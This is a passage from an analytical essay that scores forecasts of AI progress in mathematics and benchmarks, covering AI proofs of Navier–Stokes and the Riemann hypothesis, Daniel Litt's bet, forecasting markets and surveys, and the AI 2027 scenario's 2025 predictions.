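Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. They argued that known techniques are enough for olympiad problems but not for a Millennium problem, which needs new concepts, and some thought a solution would take an entirely new kind of AI. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said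 in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

Hassabis's year and a half ended around July 2026, and a rival company produced the proof in September. He was right about the problem and missed the date by only about two months. The experts who dismissed the hint had a fair point about company announcements in general, but most of them gave this one too little weight.

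### Dan Mayland's 2%, 40% and 80%

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, interviewed superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's research, about his answers. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he reached 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Mayland started with what counts as "solved". As he read the question, the Clay Institute has to accept the solution, which it will consider only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the question to resolve yes by the end of 2027, a solution would have to have been published by the end of 2025 and approved as soon as the two years were up. The Poincaré conjecture had taken seven years from publication to prize. Mayland thought the chance for 2027 was negligible and was pleased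 to find a detail that let him lower his forecast almost to zero.

The 2% therefore mostly reflected the rules, and we can infer almost nothing from it about when he expected a proof. His 40% for 2030 is more informative. Because of the same two-year wait, a solution must be published by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030, so he gave at least a 40% chance to publication within about three years and three months. Journals also take time to referee a long proof, so he must have put much of that 40% on a proof by 2027 or early 2028.

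For a base rate, Mayland noted that the seven problems were on average about 100 years old and that mathematicians had solved one. He rejected counting one solution in the 25 years since 2000, but that period is fairer because the Clay Institute picked problems that were still open in 2000. None of them could have been solved earlier, so including the earlier years makes progress look slower than it was. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year, or about 13% by the end of 2028. Spreading one solution over seven problems for a century gives about 3% for the same period. With either figure, most of his 40% must come from something other than the base rate.

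Mayland called Hassabis's hint the biggest factor in his forecast, and said that the task had partly become judging whether Hassabis was a serious person. He was unsure whether benchmark scores were relevant. He also reminded himself that problems very hard for people may be easier for a machine.

He then did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He considered that he might have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. He thought the second was more likely, because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI would not get worse.

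The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about 20% for 2030, half of Mayland's figure. Mayland suggested that some panelists had not seen the DeepMind statement, or that the Clay rules had lowered their forecasts. But the rules cannot have affected everyone equally, because anyone who applied them strictly would have put 2027 near zero, and the median expert gave 10%. Some panelists were probably forecasting a proof and others the institute's decision, so the medians mix answers to two questions.

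If the 2027 question resolves no, as it almost certainly will on Mayland's reading, his 2% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01 (lower is better). If the question had required only a proof, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.81. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off". It was far too low as a forecast of a proof, but it may still get a very good official score.

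### Proof, acceptance and prize

The agents found the proof on 5 September 2026, and OpenAI published it three days later. It is less clear when mathematicians accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reported at the time that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted it. In late October, Todd thought formal validation could take several years.

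The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) lists signs of acceptance that the institute may consider, including journal articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognize the solution. If the institute finds that mathematicians generally accept a solution, and two years have passed since publication, it can appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution. Even if a journal had published the proof within days, the institute could not have awarded a prize before September 2028.

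The prize may never be awarded. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim it, but this matters less than The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggests, because the institute doesn't take submissions and tracks published solutions itself. Someone still has to get the proof into a suitable outlet. The institute can also withhold the prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit, and under its rules it must pay special attention to whether a solution depends on insights that others had already published. Both rules could matter here, given the work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa, Buckmaster and Alpöge.

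Forecasting platforms had their own conditions. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 55% on 2025–2029 and 35% on 2030–2049, though only 46 people had traded. The year that counts is the year of a peer-reviewed paper, so there is no need to wait for a prize. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the question with the December 2035 median, forecasters still left 7.3% for dates after 2070. These were the positions once OpenAI had published:

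| Forecast | Made | Probability or median | What it still needed after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Median about 2054 | Nothing, but it has no official resolution |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 55% for 2025–2029 | Peer-reviewed paper or Clay acceptance |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Clay acceptance, on Mayland's reading |
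| Mayland | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 | Clay acceptance |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 | Peer-reviewed paper |

Manifold and Metaculus also require the AI to have worked on its own. Manifold limits human help to setting up the system, choosing public training data and checking the formatting, and forbids people from adding new mathematical insights. OpenAI says that its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so its staff may not have added any insights. But the staff also chose which problem to concentrate on, moved agents around and passed ideas between groups, which goes beyond the help Manifold allows. The proof may therefore not qualify there, even after publication. The Metaculus question uses a vaguer phrase, "operating independently".

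Of these forecasts, only the survey's looks like a jump from unlikely to resolved. The panel's 10% for 2027 would also look like one if the question had been about the proof alone. Forecasters on the two platforms gave mid-range probabilities for the period before 2030, even though their questions required publication as well as a proof.

### Daniel Litt's wager

Daniel Litt, a number theorist and geometer at the University of Toronto, bet money on a closely related question and conceded before the Navier–Stokes result. He made the bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, one of the people behind FrontierMath. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. By March 2030, AI would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. It would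 have to do so without detailed guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it. Litt would be the judge.

Litt gave three-to-one odds, so he would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won. That is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has less than a 25% chance. He thought AI was quite likely to help with such a paper by 2030 and quite unlikely to write one alone. Traders on Besiroglu's Manifold market were less skeptical. The price was 63% in October 2025, 56% on Besiroglu's page in December, and 63% again in April 2026.

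In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose, and that he had misjudged both what existing models could do and what was coming (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems.

No AI had yet produced the kind of paper the bet describes. Litt told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he expected one very soon. In 2025 he had noticed that the models knew far more than any mathematician but did not do good research, and concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these were easier to add than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' strengths made up for the lack. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work still covers only a small part of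 what mathematicians do.

The Navier–Stokes proof would not have met the bet's ordinary terms, because it isn't number theory and, at GPT-6 Astra's prices, it cost about 65 times the budget. Litt had said in 2025 that a single result on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis should count anyway if the AI proved it autonomously.

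## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Ten weeks after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had guided Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through much of the work, so the proof would probably not have met Litt's condition that the AI work autonomously. AI had already produced hundreds of new mathematical results before the release, but most forecasters had still expected this proof to take years.

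### The proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the primes, and states that all of the function's zeros have a real part of 1/2, except for a well-understood set called the trivial zeros.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an easier way to state the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this assumption by no more than about √n times a slowly growing factor. For n = 1 trillion, √n is 1 million, and there are about 37.6 billion primes.

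Alpöge's own timeline, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant". It ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November, with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that covers a family of related functions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he waited until the morning of 20 November to publish.

Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, which is how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, and which you can detect by differentiating. You can't differentiate a whole number, so the method has no obvious counterpart for the primes. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed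 imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain has √X links.

Claude's attempts at a readable explanation came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean version, which is 17 million lines long. The same day, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof.

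There is little worry that the hypothesis was translated into Lean wrongly, which would have made the computer verify a different statement, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a version that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mistranslation is a common worry about Lean, and Gasarch (2026) had raised it about OpenAI's results in October in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

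### What forecasters expected

Metaculus has a long-running question on when anyone, human or machine, will resolve the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 its 65 forecasters gave a median date of April 2044, and their middle 50% range was June 2030 to February 2075, according to a list of similar questions next to *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021).

The first of those dates matters more for 2026 than the median does. The forecasters gave a 25% chance to a proof before the middle of 2030, which is 5% to 6% a year if the chance was about the same each year. That is much more than a date in the 2040s suggests, but still far below 20%.

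A smaller group on Metaculus was much less optimistic. In November 2025, a list beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) included a question about each of the remaining Millennium problems, and its 21 forecasters gave a median date of December 2059 for Riemann. That was more than 15 years later than the larger group's forecast for nearly the same event.

The median forecast on the main question was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that these medians include stale forecasts and assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026".

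The median of 2035 still limits what the probability for 2026 could plausibly have been. With a constant hazard rate (the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened yet), the median implies about 8% a year, and 1% for the last seven weeks of 2026. If the forecast was as lopsided towards early dates as the one from 2025, the probability for those weeks was a little under 2%. To reach 20%, forecasters would have had to put two-fifths of their probability for the next eight or nine years into those seven weeks. The resolution therefore counts as a jump if the deadline is the end of 2026.

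Most of the betting markets covered narrower questions. On Manifold's question of whether OpenAI would be first to prove the hypothesis before 2027, the price was 5% in December 2025 and 3% by March 2026. If traders thought OpenAI had a one-in-three chance of being first, given that someone proved it by then, those prices would imply a 15% and then a 9% chance of a proof by anyone. Even those figures may overstate what traders believed. One commenter put the chance for the year below one in 100,000 but thought betting against it wasn't worth tying up play money for so long.

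Low estimates had also been right until then. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave a 1% chance that an AI would write out a proof by the end of that year, and none did.

Traders in a tiny Manifold market on how the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by 2028 predicted the method better than the date. At different times up to early 2026, they put 8% and 20% on a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% on AI alone. The rules required publication in a prestigious journal, which lowered all these figures.

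Forecasts with longer deadlines were much higher. According to the price-tracking site Coinrithm, Manifold traders in June 2026 gave a 41.9% chance, well inside the middle range, that AI would resolve the hypothesis before 2035. If that chance were spread evenly over the period, about 3% would fall in the rest of 2026.

The superforecasters on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, provide the fairest test. Williams reports that in the panel's thirteenth wave they gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. "Additional" means beyond Navier–Stokes, so they had seen that result, and the deadline was at most a few months away. Riemann was one of the five problems left, so their forecast implies a chance of at most 10% for it. The Clay Institute waits two years before awarding a prize, which would make 10% far too high for an official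 award, so they were presumably forecasting a proof.

Terence Tao's forecast of 2050 was the one people quoted most often afterwards. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, cites it alongside the Metaculus median and dates it to about a month earlier, which would be mid-October. Williams writes that Tao "speculated" that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, with no probability attached, so the forecast can't be scored and shouldn't be treated as a median.

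Explaining in March why he thought the problem was hard, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's account of combining two quite different ideas fits the second possibility fairly well. Tao may have correctly described what the proof would require but misjudged how long AI would need to find it.

| Date | Forecast | Rough chance for 2026 |
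|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Metaculus: median April 2044 | 5–6% |
| November 2025 | Second Metaculus question: median December 2059 | 2% |
| June 2026 | Manifold: 41.9% for AI before 2035 | 3% for the rest of the year |
| July 2026 | Metaculus: median in the 2040s | 1.5–2.5% for the rest of the year |
| Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters: 10% for any further Millennium problem | At most 10% |
| About mid-October 2026 | Tao: 2050 | None given |
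| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus: median 2035 | 1–2% for the rest of the year |

Except for the 10% and 5–6% entries, the figures in the last column assume a constant hazard rate. The figure in the final row also assumes the shape of the 2025 forecast.

### The warnings

In the spring there was little public sign of an attempt to solve the problem. In May 2026, Scientific American published *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. A forecaster who looked only at human effort had reason to expect a long wait.

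The first hint of AI progress in this area came in August, when Anthropic announced a paper by an unreleased version of Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a fair correction of the hype but a worse guide for forecasters, because the paper also showed that Anthropic had a private model doing serious work on primes.

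OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. Later that month, nine researchers, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, formed a group to advise OpenAI on releasing a batch of its unpublished results. Torres (2026) reported this in *No. 027* on 28 September, so anyone following the news had a week's notice that something large was coming.

The batch came out on 6 October. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, Williams 706 significant results and Quanta Magazine 377 results. The counts may differ partly because some manuscripts prove the same result, as OpenAI released two different proofs of the result that mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis.

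That result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The real parts of the non-trivial zeros were already known to lie between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's model showed that they all lie between 0.125 and 0.875. On a problem list from a 2026 workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics, showing that none exceeds 0.99999 would have counted as progress. The strip the model ruled out between 0.875 and 1 is 12,500 times as wide as the one on that list. The result limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to about n^(7/8), compared with about n^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. Aaronson thought it already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

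The October release should also have made people doubt their estimates of how long such problems take to solve. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Gasarch, who works in that field, had predicted a proof by 2046. He wrote that his prediction was literally right but really wrong, because in January he had expected a proof to take 10 to 20 years.

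The Metaculus median moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 in mid-November, a change of between 5 and 15 years. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the yearly chance of a proof roughly doubled, from between 3% and 5% to about 8%, which still left a proof in 2026 very unlikely. There are no documented figures in between, so nobody can divide the change among the August paper, Navier–Stokes and the October release. If Häggström's dating is right, Tao gave his date of 2050 after the October release.

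Some caution was reasonable, because partial results on famous problems often lead nowhere for decades. OpenAI had also tried its new model on every remaining Millennium problem in September and solved only Navier–Stokes, which was evidence that Riemann was out of reach for that approach. According to Quanta Magazine, almost all of the October results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge returned to Claude repeatedly with his own expertise. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first method could easily have underestimated the second. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement made on the day of the release, so the event that gave forecasters reason for caution also seems to have given him a starting point.

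Few of the Metaculus forecasters can have known that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. His work was relevant because the question allowed for a human proof. He says his draft of more than 900 pages is far from ready, and it may not hold up.

On the evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, citing the 3/8 result. His answer was better than most, but it can't be scored either, because he didn't give a probability.

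### Claude's forecast of 0.05%

Claude predicted the proof no better than people did. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05%. Mowshowitz reports that Claude called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated" for the level of effort involved.

So Claude was judging how far a given amount of work would get in a short time. A short window justifies a low number, but not one as low as 0.05%. A 0.05% chance every 40 days is about 0.5% a year, and at that rate the median wait for a proof would be around 150 years. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.9% for 40 days, so a forecast taken from the public median would have exceeded Claude's ceiling, and even that median turned out to be far too late.

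Claude later reviewed its mistakes. The biggest was that it hadn't treated being asked the question as evidence. People don't often ask whether someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis in the next 40 days, and one good reason to ask is that somebody may just have done it. If Claude had allowed a 2% chance that a valid proof already existed, its forecast should have been at least 2%, or 40 times its actual forecast. Mowshowitz says there were other errors too, and that the confidence was "entirely unearned".

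If the deadline was the end of 2026, the forty-day window suggests that the exchange took place on 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement. The proof would already have been public, without Claude knowing about it, so the 0.05% would not count as a jump. It would be closer to the virology panel's uncertainty about the present.

Under the log score, a forecast of 0.05% costs 7.6 if the event happens, about twice as much as one of 2%.

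### The market on P versus NP

After the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, attention moved to P versus NP, another Millennium problem. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes it as the question of whether every problem whose solution can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly. Aaronson thinks it is now clearly the biggest problem left. In November 2025, the 21 Metaculus forecasters who had forecast 2059 for Riemann forecast September 2072 for P versus NP.

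Kalshi has a market on when someone will resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, according to the writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but he thinks 5% was too low to begin with and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He objects more to the prices for other dates. Traders were giving a 16% chance to a verified resolution in the 37 days left in 2026, which he considers too high. He considers the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

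The arithmetic supports him on the first point. At a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance before 2028 implies only about a 6% chance by the end of 2026, while a 16% chance every 37 days implies about 85% before 2028. The two prices are consistent only if traders expected much faster progress in December than afterwards. They may have suspected that somebody already had a proof, as Alpöge had for four days before he published.

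Going from 5% to 50% on news about a different problem looks extreme, but it can be consistent. Suppose a trader had given the Riemann proof a chance r of arriving when it did, and thought that this chance would be q if P versus NP were going to fall before 2028. After the Riemann proof, her probability for P versus NP should be

5% × q / r

Since q can't be more than 1, this reaches 50% only if r was 10% or less. If r was 2%, close to what the Metaculus median implied, q has to be 20%. A trader whom the proof had surprised could therefore go from 5% to 50% without contradicting herself, but one who had given it a 15% chance could do so only if she also decided that her original 5% had been a mistake.

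The better argument for a smaller change is that P versus NP may be a different kind of problem. Gasarch mentions one known barrier to solving it. Many proofs about computation would still work if every program could consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers a certain type of question. With some oracles P equals NP, and with others it doesn't, so no proof of that type can settle the question. This rules out many familiar techniques, and AI would have to find a different one. But many mathematicians had also expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new ideas, and it was still resolved before 2035.

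## AI questions that were forecast well or expected too early

People remember the MATH score, the olympiad gold and the Riemann proof because these results surprised them. Forecasts that came true and events that never happened attract little attention, so anyone who collects surprises afterwards will conclude that forecasters did badly.

By mid-2021, Metaculus had 41 questions asking when some AI event would happen, and seven had resolved. Over the whole set, forecasters had if anything expected too much, although 41 questions are too few to show this with any confidence. Of the five events they had thought at least 75% likely by then, only two had happened. Of the 30 they had thought less than 25% likely, three had happened. Taken alone, the seven resolved questions misleadingly suggest that forecasters badly underestimated AI, because a question about an event expected far in the future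 can resolve soon only if the event comes early. Six of the seven events came before the forecasters' median date, and five came before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening.

### Metaculus questions up to 2023

Forecasters also expected too much on yes-or-no questions from the same period. Their forecasts on 41 possible developments implied that 17 or 18 would happen by their deadlines, but 11 did. A result that low would have about a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent, but the true chance is higher because one slow year for AI affects many questions at once. Some questions resolved "no" because nobody tried, or because a system met the technical requirement but its developers never submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

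Forecasters who predicted quantities were much too sure of their numbers, but they had no clear lean toward faster or slower progress. Of 16 results, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress. Only two fell within the forecasters' middle 50% range, where about eight would have if the forecasts were well calibrated.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each result fell in the forecast distribution. Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased.

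The spread was even because two errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that these questions can show that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect but matters less in the world than they expect. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

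The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' resolved questions about quantities (higher is better). When forecasters expected too much, they tended to be far off. In those cases, results fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th, a range that should hold four times as many. Accuracy didn't depend on how long after closing to forecasts a question resolved, or on how many people had answered it.

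Forecasters did slightly better in other samples. In an earlier, smaller tournament, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities, and Prieto found no bias in their 34 resolved forecasts. Metaculus scored all 152 AI questions that had resolved by early 2023 and found its forecasts clearly better than chance.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

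Five questions were about benchmarks, one of which was FrontierMath. Of the other four, RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems to fix in real software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
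|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

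Epoch AI counts Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the top score by 20 points, as the one clear miss among the benchmarks. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

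Respondents were reasonably well calibrated. About 77% of their 80% intervals contained the result, although fewer than half of those who answered a question gave an interval. None of these results looks like a jump, since more than half of the intervals contained the result even on revenue, the question where respondents did worst.

Several of the misses started from a wrong figure. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the organizers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% from the correct figure and halved the error. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might bring unwelcome attention.

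The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. On 20 December, midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%. This was too high a starting point for forecasts because it came from the best of five attempts, and the survey's rules allowed only one. Some respondents reasoned that a benchmark already at 72% would soon be close to its maximum.

The revenue question asked about annualized revenue, which is what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Its starting figure used a four-month-old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have brought that total to about $22 billion. The rest of the gap between the forecast and the outcome is forecasting error, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents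 who explained their answers had assumed it would double or triple.

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of these, partly through luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 passed that median before the end of the year. People who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. The two groups combined gave a forecast of 40%, which was almost exactly right. The later group had started from OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3, but Epoch AI never measured more than about 19% for the model.

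People who expected faster AI progress in general were not better at forecasting these questions. Respondents who thought machines would outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who gave later dates, a difference well within chance. An analyst at Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The analyst now attributes that forecast to reading too much into o3.

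### OpenAI's risk ratings

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance of one for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised both ratings within months.

Respondents gave a 30% chance that a model would reach the "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could reach it by inventing a truly new threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents thought both were unlikely. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the definition.

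That resolution is debatable because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues expected at the time that the weapons question would be resolved as ambiguous. The average Brier score for the median forecasts is 0.26 with that question included, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without it. A high rating from OpenAI is also weaker evidence of danger than a laboratory result, and the 2025 trial with novices found no sign that AI helped them with laboratory work. A fourth question, about models' ability to persuade people, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

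### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which, during 2027, AI automates all coding and then improves itself to far beyond human ability. Eli Lifland, who had been surprised by the MATH score in 2022, co-wrote it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's many figures for 2025 with what happened.

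They found that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% after more data came in. The number depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, which they consider a worse guide.

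Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

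METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can usually complete, grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph that the scenario's forecasters had published, which contained an error. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025, which made the scenario look too fast from its starting point onwards.

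The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numerical forecasts. It described assistants for everyday computer tasks that were impressive in demonstrations but struggled to find users, and coding agents that spread quickly among programmers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most such predictions to be on schedule, but they were grading their own work, and a loosely worded description is easier to satisfy than a number.

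A pace of 65% or 75% shows that forecasters who take rapid progress seriously can expect things too early, but the scenario can't be scored as a probability forecast because it follows a single path and gives no odds. If progress had continued at 65% of the original pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's own median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

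Scoring such predictions only by their dates can be too harsh. Demis Hassabis's hint about a Millennium problem missed its deadline, but it was more useful than most forecasts from the same year.

### Markets on unsolved FrontierMath problems

In 2026, real-money traders gave mid-range odds to an AI achievement in research mathematics that later happened. The markets concerned FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A purpose-built program checks each proposed solution.

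AI had solved one of them before trading began. As Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports, it was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had been unable to prove it themselves. Kalshi then opened markets on whether AI would solve another before July 2026, before October, or before 2027. These were the prices:

| Deadline | 27 March 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
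| Before July 2026 | 40% | 35% |
| Before October 2026 | 71% | 72% |
| Before 2027 | 73% | 77% |

The March prices come from PredictMarketCap's *When will any AI solves at least 1 Frontier Math* (2026), and the June prices from ClearMarket's *Will AI solve another Frontier Math Problem by December 31, 2025?* (2026), whose title has the wrong year. By June the three markets together had only about $21,000 in trades, and their prices weren't very consistent. Traders gave a 35% chance of a solution in the four weeks before July, but their prices implied only about an 18% chance for the whole last quarter if there had been no solution by October.

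Six days later, on 9 June, David Roe, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, got a solution from Claude Fable 5. The problem concerns the 2-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory. The checking program accepted the solution. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂*, the program's acceptance was strong evidence but not a full proof, and on 6 July Roe and a colleague were still working on a proof. Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by AI and credits Claude Fable 5 with the first solution.

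The July market's outcome therefore depends on whether a correct answer without a proof counts as solving the problem. Kalshi's rules didn't cover this and named no outside source to settle it, so the decision was up to the exchange's staff. At a price of 35%, the market's Brier score is 0.42 if the answer counts and 0.12 if it doesn't.

The outcomes for the later deadlines are much clearer. On 12 August Epoch AI provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI, after three people and Claude constructed a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones with special properties. Either this solution or the earlier one should be enough for the October and year-end markets to resolve yes. Their June prices of 72% and 77% would then have good Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.05.

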